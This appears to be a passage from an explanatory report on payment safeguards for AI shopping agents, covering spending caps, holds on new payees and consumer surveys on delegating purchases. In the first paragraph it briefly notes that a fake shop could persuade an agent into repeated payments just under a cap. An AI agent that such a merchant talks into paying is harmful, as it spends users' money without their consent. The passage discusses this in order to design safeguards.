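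Many users would prefer a spending cap to repeated questions. YouGov found that 81 percent of likely users would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorization, and 48 percent would not allow more than $25. Once set, a cap needs no attention. In the 200-payment example, a cap of $25 per payment would stop the same 10 payments as the rule for new payees. But a fake shop could charge $24 without the user being asked, as many times as it could persuade the agent to pay, so the user would still need a running total.

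Surveys differ on how much freedom people want to give agents. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that 69 percent would let AI buy something without approving each purchase. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying by itself, even within limits they had set. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which only about one in ten would allow it. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, since someone may be willing to let an agent reorder soap but not choose a sofa.

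People seem more willing to let an AI agent shop for them when they can undo its purchases. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* reports that interest rises sharply when users can preview, approve and reverse an agent's actions. But most respondents were answering about products they have never used. A provider could learn more by randomly assigning users either a spending cap alone or a cap with a hold on payments to new payees, then comparing the groups' losses and canceled purchases and counting how many users switched the hold off.
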